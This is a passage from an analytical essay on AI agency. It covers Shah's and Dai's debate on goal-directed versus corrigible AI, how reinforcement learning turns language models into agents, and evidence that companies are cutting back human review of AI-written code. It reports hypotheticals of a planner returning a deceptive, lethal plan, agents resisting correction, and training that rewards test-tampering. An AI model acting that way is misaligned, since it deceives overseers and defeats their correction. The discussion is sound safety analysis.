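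Shah's argument therefore refutes one specific inference, that a superintelligent AI will be coherent, will therefore maximize expected utility, and will therefore have goals and seek power. He later showed that this inference must be missing a step by considering a universe without chance, in which the AI knows exactly what each action will lead to. In that universe, the theorem implies little more than that an AI that picks A over B and B over C will also pick A over C, which alone gives no reason to predict that the AI will take over the world.

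He made a similar point about the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. A utility function might assign 1 to good histories and 0 to bad ones, but mistakenly assign 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe. That function is slightly wrong, but the error would cause only a sore toe. The fear makes sense for functions that get a broad concept wrong, such as what people value in their lives.

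The argument doesn't show that capable AI will lack goals. It also doesn't refute a weaker claim, which some readers think Yudkowsky was making, that if an agent has goals, it will pursue them badly unless its choices are coherent. Other critics reply that training rewards good results, so it would remove any tendency to run in circles. They may well be right, but their reason depends on how people train AI. Shah accepted reasons of this kind, and his point was that the theorem cannot replace them.

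### Shah's alternatives and Wei Dai's objections

One design without long-term goals was Shah's agent, which would plan only for the day. It might still carry out a year's work, but the person who set its tasks each morning would hold the long-term goal.

Another of Shah's examples was a corrigible agent, which lets people correct it or switch it off. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to resist this, since it won't achieve the goal if people give it a different one. Shah found AI that imitates people harder to classify, because it may act on a goal, but one that comes from the person it copies.

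Although one can redescribe designs like these as pursuing a single goal, such as maximizing obedience, Shah wanted willingness to accept correction to be part of how the system reasons. An assistant that maximized obedience might prevent its owner from giving difficult orders, and any small error in defining obedience would matter again. He said he didn't know how to build the system he wanted, and claimed only that nobody knew enough to rule it out.

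Wei Dai, an independent researcher who had long written about AI safety, was about equally pessimistic about AI with and without goals. He thought goal-directed agents had three advantages.

- **Theory.** Researchers have a mathematical theory of agents with goals, and even informal thinking about corrigible agents confused Dai without one. Shah agreed that this was the biggest drawback of his approach. But he thought there was no time for a formal solution and that an adequate informal one would very likely do.
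- **Efficiency.** Goal-directed agents may simply do more for the money. Shah answered that a real chance of catastrophe makes a system less efficient, and hoped to convince developers of this. He admitted that they might underestimate the danger or race each other anyway.
- **Human weakness.** An AI that follows people's instructions depends on people who may have bad judgement or fall for manipulation. Dai suggested giving an AI the goal of doing what idealized humans would want. Shah replied that this goal would also have to come from real people, and that real people could tell an obedient AI to defer to idealized ones. Dai pointed out that something might corrupt them before they got that far. Shah granted this, and said it was unclear whether AI without goals could offer the same protection.

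Dai also asked why somebody couldn't build an AGI agent by connecting a few services. Shah imagined a planner that thinks for an hour and returns a plan, and an executor that carries out the next step. Both are bounded, and he at first said the combination would have no instrumental goals. Dai asked him to suppose the task was to cure cancer. Even with an hour's limit, the planner could return a plan that kills everybody and deceives anyone who might object. Shah changed his mind and thought the instrumental goals would be in the plan, which seemed easier to deal with, although he couldn't really say why. People could at least read the plan before it was carried out, but Dai expected somebody in a hurry to skip this step.

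Drexler had also discussed cancer research, which he divided into tasks such as experiments, biological modelling, project management and clinical trials, with regulators and doctors overseeing the parts that affect patients. He found it hard to imagine developers treating all this as one task for one generic system. This answers Dai only if people divide the work that way, which depends more on developers' choices than on what AI can do.

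Dai's most damaging objection was about timing. Drexler hoped people would use superintelligent services to prepare their defences before any AGI agent appeared. Dai found reasons in the arguments to think AGI agents would not come before the services, but hardly any to think they would come much later. Shah agreed that this was an important crux and that the arguments were not strong enough to convince everybody.

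### What the services view predicts

In 2019 a participant in an online forum asked for the boldest near-term predictions of CAIS. Shah, who had written the best-known summary of Drexler's model, replied that it was compatible with very fast progress. He said it was also consistent with the fact that a machine translation system built on a general learning method can beat one built on hand-made grammar rules. But it predicts poor returns from building one AI with a broad understanding of the world and then asking it to perform surgery all day. Shah warned that he and Drexler probably disagreed about how much generality matters.

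These expectations, like those of the other side, came without deadlines:

- **Methods will become more general, but the best system for a task will be a specialized one.** CAIS as Shah explained it, 2019. One general model that beats specialized systems across many tasks would count against it.
- **Integrated systems will gradually replace structured collections of services.** Shah, early 2019, disagreeing with Drexler. He expected the structured version of each task to come first and to lose once there was enough data, computing power and model capacity.
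- **AI will automate AI research piece by piece, without a single self-improving agent at the centre.** Drexler, January 2019. People may keep any role in the process.
- **Broad, high-level services will arrive before self-modifying AGI agents, which will add little of value.** Drexler, January 2019. In places he said only that services "readily could" come first.
- **Stronger optimization for bounded tasks will reduce off-task behaviour.** Drexler, January 2019. This holds only if the score includes the costs of resources and side effects.
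- **People will give up tactical decisions and keep strategic ones.** Drexler, January 2019. The claim covers senior decision-makers, including those under strong competitive pressure.
- **Highly capable AI can exist without long-term goals.** Shah, December 2018 and January 2019. This is a claim about what is possible.

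## How language models were turned into agents

Developers built the agents of 2024–2026 differently from the game-playing systems of 2019. They trained a network to predict text, taught it to follow instructions and connected it to tools. They also used reinforcement learning, but on a model that had already learned a great deal.

### Predicting text and following instructions

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text it gives every possible next token a probability, and training changes the network so that the token that actually came next gets a higher one. For a text of *T* tokens, training reduces

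loss = −(1/*T*) Σ log P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*. If the model gave the right token a probability of 50%, that token adds about 0.7 to the sum before averaging. If the model gave it 1%, it adds about 4.6.

This formula has no term for a task, a user or any outcome in the world, but predicting text well requires knowledge. For example, many web pages contain a bug report followed by a programmer's correction, and a model that has learned how programs work will predict the correction better than one that has learned only how programmers write.

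This stage produces a base model, which has many abilities but uses them erratically. Given a bug report, it may write a correction or another bug report, because web pages contain both. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested base models on maths problems without worked examples. The models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers, but with enough tries they also solved hard problems.

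Instruction training teaches a language model to usually continue a request with a useful answer. Developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to predict the answers. Many add a round of RL, in which a second network, the reward model, scores each answer by how much people would probably like it. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, researchers had used RL to make chatbots more helpful and less toxic before DeepSeek applied it to maths and code.

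The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on the model of that name. The company trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged which answer in each pair was better, so AI was already doing part of AI development, much as Drexler had expected.

The reliability of such scores depends on the judge's accuracy. In a later addition to the essay on tool AI, Gwern noted that human raters easily mistake fluent but wrong text for correct text, and called this a serious obstacle to OpenAI's training of GPT-3 and GPT-4.

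After instruction training, the model is a chatbot. It gives advice and waits for the next question, so it is still a tool.

### One bug, step by step

A scaffold can turn a language model from a tool into an agent. It passes text to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and passes back the results. Suppose a flight-booking site shows the wrong arrival date for flights that land after midnight, and a programmer asks an agent to fix it.

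1. The scaffold gives the model the programmer's request and a list of tools: search the code, read a file, edit a file, run the tests.
2. The model writes a request to search for "arrival date". The scaffold runs the search and adds the result, two file names, to the text.
3. The model asks to read the first file. The code there simply copies the departure date.
4. The model writes a correction that adds a day whenever the arrival time is earlier than the departure time. The scaffold changes the file.
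5. The model asks for the tests, and one fails. A flight leaves Tokyo at 5 p.m. and lands in Los Angeles at 11 a.m. on the same day, because of the time difference. The site now shows the next day.
6. The model drops its first idea. Its new code adds the length of the flight to the departure time and converts the result to local time at the destination.
7. The tests pass. The model writes a summary without asking for another tool, and the scaffold stops.

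At every step the model only produced text. It reacted to the failed test because the failure had become part of the text it was continuing.

The two steps that Karnofsky described, calculating an action and carrying it out, are still separate here. A programmer can make the scaffold wait for a person's approval before each action, so the same model can serve as a tool or an agent depending on a few lines of code. Gwern wrote that the worry that a tool might plan like an agent had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents. This remark came after GPT-3's release in 2020, so it doesn't count as foresight.

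The network doesn't change while the loop runs. The model can take account of what it has tried because the scaffold keeps adding to the text. Whether it can use that experience in the next job depends on what the scaffold saves, which was Shah's point about external memory.

A loop lets a model solve some problems that extra guesses would not. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) built a small loop in which a model could search a set of ten paragraphs before answering. To find the nationality of a film's director, the model first has to find out who the director is, so it can't write the second search until it has the result of the first.

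But an agent can also make a mistake at each step. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it will finish a 20-step task 36% of the time and a 100-step task less than 1% of the time. Agents can recover, as the one above did, but a model trained mostly on finished work has had few examples of recovery to learn from. Gwern described the same weakness in Go programs that learn only from human games. Some strategies are so bad that good players never try them, so the training data contains no replies to them and the program may play badly against them.

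### Rewarding the result

Models can get this practice through outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model makes complete attempts at a task, software checks the final results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Maths and programming suit this method because software can compare a maths answer with the correct one or run tests on a program.

DeepSeek used a form of RL called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older method trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO instead has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. For an attempt with reward *r*ᵢ, it calculates the advantage

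*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the agent makes eight separate attempts at the arrival-date bug and two of them pass the tests. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433.

- Each pass gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73.
- Each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

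Training then makes the text of the two successful attempts more likely and the text of the six failures less likely. The advantages depend on how many attempts pass:

| Passes out of eight | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces rarer successes more strongly. But if all the attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025) points out that this happens when tasks are much too easy or much too hard for the model.

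GRPO also limits how far the model can move. Training tries to increase the average, over all attempts, of

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*) − β × KL

where ρ compares how probable the text is under the new version of the model with how probable it was under the version that wrote it. If ρ has already moved more than ε in the direction that the advantage favours, moving it further brings no gain. KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference version, and β sets the penalty for this.

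DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to a base model, without instruction training. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had to write out its reasoning before its answer, but it got no examples of good reasoning. It earned reward only for a correct answer and for keeping to the format. At each training step it made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's average score on a 2024 American maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps. When DeepSeek took the most common of several answers, the score was 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's.

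The model also began to write much longer reasoning, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and both the score and the length of the answers jumped. At one point the model suddenly began to use "wait" much more often when it went back over its work.

A language model that reasons at length before it answers is called a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was one, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the company brought back the earlier training stages. It first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then used RL, did another round of instruction training, and finished with RL that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

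### From answers to long tasks

An attempt can also be a whole run of the loop, with many tool calls. The episode then begins with the programmer's request and ends with the final tests. Zhai and colleagues list several systems that learned this way, including Agent-R1, ReTool and Agent-Q. Shah pointed out in 2019 that RL training ran in episodes. That is still true of this method, so nothing that happens after the final tests affects the reward.

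A single reward at the end makes long tasks harder to learn from. As *FIPO* (2026) explains, GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit. Suppose one of the six failed attempts found the true cause of the bug and then misspelled the name of a time zone. Training then makes both the correct diagnosis and the spelling mistake less likely. A successful attempt that spent an hour on the wrong file gets +1.73 for that hour, and one that tampered with the tests would get the same reward as an honest one. Some of these errors cancel out over many attempts, because good diagnoses turn up more often among the successes. But each extra step adds noise, so longer tasks will tend to need more attempts.

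Training on long tasks also takes more time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in its training. If each had been an hour-long software task, the total would have been about 600 years, which a company could spread over thousands of computers. If each had been a year as chief executive, the total would have been 5.3 million years, and every attempt would have needed a company to run. This was why Shah doubted that ordinary RL could produce an AI chief executive.

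### Does RL add abilities?

A higher score after RL can mean that a model solves new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve once in a while. Yue and colleagues tried to tell the two apart with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If each try at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

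A model that solves a problem in 1% of its tries therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256.

On a hypothetical test with two problems, a base model solves one in 10% of its tries and the other in 2%, so it scores 6% on average with one try and nearly 100% with 256. After RL, it solves the easier problem in 90% of its tries and never solves the harder one. Its average score with one try rises to 45%, but it can't score above 50% with any number of tries.

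Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in maths, programming and problems that included pictures. The RL models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them once each had tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of maths problems, the largest base model they tested solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 tries.

A model with that many tries may guess some of the answers. To check, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. On one set of school maths problems, the base model had solved 25 such problems and had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is unlikely because an answer has to pass all the tests.

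Yue and colleagues concluded that the RL methods then in use made models better at finding solutions the base model could already produce. Their evidence that RL produced no new solutions is weaker, because the main comparison used only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model, even when each had many tries. The models were fairly small, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL, or RL with tools, would change the result.

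One objection is that pass@*k* can fall even while a model learns something new, because it may lose more problems than it gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the losses to too much training. It tracked a fixed set of problems that the base model had failed to solve, and some of them became solvable during RL. That supports the objection, but selecting problems this way can exaggerate the gains. A problem that a model solves once in 200 tries on average has a 28% chance of going unsolved in 256 tries. Some of these problems will therefore look newly solvable on a second test even if the model has learned nothing, so one has to compare the gains with those from retesting the unchanged base model.

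Zhai and colleagues asked whether tools make a difference. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had instruction training, giving it 200 questions with eight attempts at each and a reward for correct answers. They then tested it on 100 new questions that required two linked searches, like the one about the film director. With one try per question, the original model did slightly better than the RL model, at 36.3% against 33.5%. With 64 tries, the RL model solved 81 questions and the original solved 77. The RL model therefore gained more from extra tries, whereas Yue and colleagues had found that base models caught up as the number of tries increased.

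The paper calls this a real expansion of what the agent can do, but the RL model solved only five questions that the original couldn't, and it failed one that the original could solve. If chance alone decided each of these six cases, a split at least that uneven would come up about 22% of the time. The paper's own analysis also suggests that RL mostly shifted the model towards strategies it already had.

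The comparison with imitation is stronger evidence. Zhai and colleagues trained another copy of the model to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 questions, and it solved 73 of the test questions. The RL model solved nine that the imitator missed and missed one that the imitator solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The result fits Gwern's argument that a system learns things from its own attempts that it can't learn from watching experts, though it covers only one small model and one kind of question.

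In the most informative experiment, from *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small language models to carry out two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. The test problems required chains of two to four operations.

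Models that had practised two operations separately could do each almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that chained them, even in 64 tries. RL then did not help two of the three models, but it raised the third's single-try success rate from 0% to 48%. Qu checked that model's training records and found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once before RL. Those few successes were apparently enough for RL to learn from.

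Qu also showed some models 100 examples of chained problems before RL. One of them, Qwen3-1.7B, then solved 6% of the test problems with one try and 18% with 64 tries. After RL, it solved 45% with one try, more than it had solved with 64 tries before. When shown 300 examples instead, the same model solved 75% with one try before RL, and RL mainly made it more reliable.

The advantage formula explains much of this. If no attempt succeeds, all the advantages are zero and training has nothing to reinforce. If successes are rare, RL can build on them, and the model may learn a way of combining skills that also works on other problems. If successes are common, the main thing left to gain is reliability. Qu's models were tiny and the puzzle was artificial, but these results suggest that Yue and colleagues could be right about some starting points and their critics about others.

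*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, a 2026 position paper, accepts that training with RL can create abilities, but attributes them to RL combined with search, interaction or new information. An agent that runs tests gets new information at every step, so on this view new abilities are more likely to appear in coding agents than in models that solve maths problems without tools.

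### How the expectations of 2019 fared

Neither Shah nor Gwern foresaw the role text prediction would play. Drexler came closest when he remarked on how much knowledge a translation system could contain. But he had expected specialized systems, and after GPT-4 he wrote that language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated.

In a reply to Gwern's essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argued that predicting fixed data is a very efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence, and that acting is a separate speciality. He compared the trained text predictor to a forklift that does the heavy lifting, and said a light adapter turns the predictor into a useful chatbot. He estimated that the predictor accounted for 99.9% of the computing for models like GPT-3.5. He agreed that people would build agents and find them useful.

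Qu's results support Barak in one respect, since RL achieved nothing until earlier training had made some successes possible. But the share of computing spent on a stage of training doesn't measure how much ability that stage adds. A short period of RL can turn a model that almost always fails into one that often succeeds, which may be all that matters to someone who wants a bug fixed. Barak's figure also describes chatbots from before reasoning models, so it doesn't show how training is divided between RL and earlier stages in later agents.

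The evidence gives these verdicts on the technical predictions:

- **AI that chooses its own data, computation and experiments will be more capable (Gwern): partly borne out.** DeepSeek-R1-Zero did better as it learned to reason for longer, and agents answer questions by choosing what to look up next. But these models got much of their knowledge from a fixed collection of text, which they did not choose. Gwern's broader claim that all problems are RL problems is harder to score. The aside about GPT-3 counts imitation as a kind of RL, and if learning to predict human text is also RL, hardly anything could contradict the claim. Gwern's view that RL is bad for learning from scratch, but the least bad way to learn to control something complex, has held up better. It describes fairly well how developers came to divide the work.
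- **RL is the most likely way for AI to exceed human performance (Shah): partly borne out.** RL took DeepSeek-R1-Zero past the average competitor in a maths contest without any human reasoning to copy. But it started from a model that had learned from a vast amount of human writing, and Shah's guess left that part out.
- **Training an AI chief executive will take something other than ordinary deep RL (Shah): not yet testable.** No experiment here comes near that job. Developers did need another method even for much smaller tasks, and it was text prediction. Shah thought that the other method might not produce goals, and text prediction by itself contains no goal for the world. But developers then put RL for results on top of it, so his hope can't rest on prediction alone.
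- **Practice on parts of a long task won't generalize to the whole (Shah): not yet testable.** Shah called the opposite view tenable but thought it unlikely even with future research. Pretraining improves the odds, because a language model has read about complete projects and careers before it practises any part of one. Zhai and colleagues trained their agent on runs of up to five rounds and listed tests on longer runs as work still to do. Agents' time horizons have grown a great deal since 2019, which may reflect this kind of generalization, or simply practice on longer tasks.

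## Did commercial pressure move AI from advising to acting?

A few lines of scaffold code determine whether a language model advises or acts, so developers could have sold the same models either way. Gwern expected buyers to prefer agents unless the agents were considerably worse. If that is right, we should find that developers build agents because agents sell, that buyers who can have both hand work to the agent instead of asking for advice, and that firms that don't build agents fall behind those that do. The last would be the strongest evidence, because if firms can ignore the commercial pressure without falling far behind, people remain free to choose other designs.

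### Who uses agents, and who pays for them

OpenAI sells a chatbot, ChatGPT, and an agent, Codex. It designed Codex for programming, but people also use it for documents and data. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) compares how three groups divided their use between the two products in June 2026.

| Group | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of the tokens produced |
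| --- | --- | --- |
| People with personal accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with company accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | nearly all | 99.8% |

The shift looks larger when measured in tokens than in users. If 99 people each get a 500-token answer from a chatbot and one person gives an agent a job on which it writes 50,000 tokens, the agent has 1% of the users but just over half of the tokens. The two products also overlap, since 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT used an outside tool and only 60.3% of those with Codex did. All six authors worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors. OpenAI's staff can use as much AI as they like, so their usage shows what people do when agents are free and colleagues know how to use them.

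Most private use is still chat. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* describes a study of 1.5 million queries, more than 70% of which were unrelated to work. Someone who asks what a doctor's letter means wants an explanation and has no task for an agent to carry out. This kind of use counts against the broad idea that advice is always a poor substitute for action, but not against Gwern's forecast, which was about competitive settings.

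Company adoption is a better test of whether commercial pressure moved AI from advising to acting. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Of these, 47% said their organizations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, but only about 20% said the same of agents. The share of organizations scaling agents in at least one part of the business rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with over $1 billion in revenue, and stayed at about 22% among smaller ones.

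Developers have a reason to sell agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concentrated early on coding, and this helped it win business customers, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Its revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of that came from businesses that pay by the token, so an agent that works on a bug for an hour brings in much more than a chatbot that suggests a cause. But these totals don't separate agents from chat. The investment site InterCapital puts the annualized revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion in February 2026. This is a weak source for such important figures, and they leave out the agents that customers build themselves on Anthropic's models.

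Some programmers now refuse to work without AI. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran an experiment in which developers had to do some of their tasks without AI. Many more than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which put some people off. A developer who won't give up AI may want to keep a chatbot or autocomplete rather than an agent, so this is better evidence of a preference for AI than for agents.

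### What the buyers got

Agents spread through large companies, but the share of companies reporting a profit from AI stayed about the same. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to their organization's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as a year earlier. The question covers all AI, not only agents, and doesn't capture growth in a company's gain, such as from 1% of earnings to 4%. But the share of respondents who reported an effect of at least 5% of earnings also stayed at about 6%.

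*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The officer chose to measure output by counting pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can check before adding them to the product. The paper draws on records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and analyzes the 564 who had been active in at least three months. These developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

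Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to coworkers in the same month. By this measure, AI raised output by 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so even this estimate may be too high. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows over time.

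There is little sign that developers inflated their output by splitting work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and its spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, asked what became of all the extra code. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. For developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone, the combined effects were:

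| What the developers produced | Compared with no AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, and releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps generally increased, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not. Either many of the extra apps weren't very good, or users need more time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, and nobody assigned the tools at random. Still, it shows how a programmer can be very happy with an agent even when the employer's finances hardly change.

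### The human reviewer as a bottleneck

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still do some of the work at each stage. In their model, every stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, while at a very high value they would be interchangeable.

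For a simplified stage in which code and human review count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½ × *C*⁻³ + ½ × *R*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *C* is the amount of code, *R* is the amount of review, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%. If the result then has to pass through a second stage of the same kind, such as preparing a release, a gain of 10% is left.

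A shortage of reviewers therefore limits how much work is worth delegating. If the team behind a flight-booking site can check ten fixes a day, an agent that writes fifty is hardly more useful than one that writes ten. But the shortage also makes review the best thing to speed up. In the formula above, doubling review raises output by 21% at first, and doubles it once code is unlimited. A company could hire more reviewers, but it will often be cheaper to let software do the checking or to skip some of it. Gwern made the same argument about the overseer at a trading firm.

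The company that He and colleagues studied mostly turned to software to review its growing number of pull requests. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Late in the study, the company began letting software approve some changes automatically.

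Public code shows a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people cause it. Contributors who run many agents at once had less than 30% of their pull requests reviewed, down from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use. In a separate sample of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review.

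Ngo had predicted that companies would take people out of the loop once those people could no longer improve on the AI's decisions. The company in He and colleagues' study began cutting back on human review before that point. Its reviewers were too slow, but nobody had shown that they were useless. They wrote about 9% more comments on changes labelled as AI-authored than on comparable ones. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes after the cutback, so quality didn't suddenly collapse. But security holes and confusing designs can go unnoticed for years, and the study couldn't measure either.

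### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

If removing people from the loop is worth something to one company, it might be worth a great deal to a whole economy. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, tried to estimate how much for the research organization RAND. He modelled two extremes. In Tool World, AI only makes people more productive. In Agent World, AI can replace any worker or researcher, and companies can run more copies whenever they have the computing power. Total output is

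Tool World: *Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × *L*)^(1−α)

Agent World: *Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × (*L* + ω*N*))^(1−α)

where *K* is capital, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of human workers, *N* is the number of agents, and ω is the number of people whose work one agent can do. The share of output that goes to capital, α, is about a third. Suppose that the agents together do as much work as all the people. The labour term doubles, and output rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, before anyone has invested the proceeds. Agents also do research, which raises *A*. In Tool World, AI helps researchers to raise *A*, but growth still depends on the number of people.

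Sytsma ran the model many times for the years 2025 to 2045, varying the uncertain quantities, such as ω, which ranged from 1 to 10. On average, Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, and according to the report its economy in 2045 was between three and almost four times as large. A few explosive runs raise these averages. The median difference was 2.6 points a year, which over twenty years would make an economy only about 1.65 times as large. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the runs, because the agents were inefficient and there was little computing power to run them.

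Most of this follows from the assumptions. Sytsma calls the faster growth unsurprising because he defined Tool World as the one that runs short of people. He also assumed that somebody has made the agents safe, that the transition costs nothing, and that agents and people are perfect substitutes. Demirer and colleagues found the opposite of that last assumption for today's coding tools, which depend heavily on human work. Both can be right, because Sytsma was describing AI that doesn't exist yet. In his model, agents make little difference when they are 10% to 50% of the research workforce, and growth rises sharply only when they exceed 90%.

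The model estimates what a society would give up by refusing agents, but it contains no rival companies or countries, so it can't show that anyone would be forced to adopt them. According to Sytsma, staying in Tool World until 2045 would be justified if the benefits in safety, stability or fairness were worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. People who thought Agent World carried a real risk of catastrophe could reasonably accept a loss that large.

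### What happened to those who held back

There is little evidence about companies that don't adopt AI. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that American public companies that had adopted its enterprise products had more assets and employees, and invested more in research, than those that had not. These are largely measures of size, and big companies may adopt earlier, so the comparison doesn't show that any company fell behind by waiting. In McKinsey's survey, most smaller organizations had not scaled agents at all, and about a fifth of all respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI.

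Some sellers of ordinary software seem to be losing business. In the same survey, 32% of organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. This puts commercial pressure on software sellers, but they can't necessarily escape it by using agents too.

Individual employees have less choice. He and colleagues mention that the online shopping company Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. Those engineers lost their jobs because their employer insisted on the tools, which is different from losing them to more productive competitors. Managers can be wrong about what makes people productive. A randomized trial by Becker and colleagues in 2025, which Demirer and colleagues cite,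 found that AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower. Later tools are better, but companies were already enthusiastic about AI at the time of the trial.

AI developers have the most to gain from agents, but even they have sometimes held back. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns while it was struggling to meet demand. This suggests that competition left some room for caution.

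One delay is limited evidence, though. Anthropic postponed a model but kept selling agents. It could also afford to wait better than most developers, because its customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Gwern had allowed that fear of disasters could slow adoption, so a temporary delay also fits his forecast. A much harder test would be a developer that stopped selling agents for several years while its rivals carried on. We could then see how much business, if any, it lost to them.

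### Favoured or unavoidable?

Commercial pressure favours AI agents if they earn more for the people who build or use them. It makes agents unavoidable only if businesses that refuse to build or use them can't survive. There is much better evidence that agents earn more than that businesses fail without them.

- **Users will prefer AI that acts to AI that advises, unless it is considerably worse (Gwern): partly borne out.** In programming, the prediction has done very well. Companies hand over large amounts of work, pay steeply rising bills for it and look for ways to check less of it by hand. Programming is also where this should happen first, since a test can often catch a mistake before it does any harm. Elsewhere, chatbots are still more widespread than agents, and it is hard to tell whether buyers find agents considerably worse or have not got round to them.
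- **Companies will remove people from the loop when those people can't improve on the AI's decisions (Ngo): not yet testable.** Nobody has measured whether the reviewers in these studies had reached that point. The company with the doubling target cut back on human review without waiting to find out, which suggests that the pressure can start sooner than Ngo assumed.
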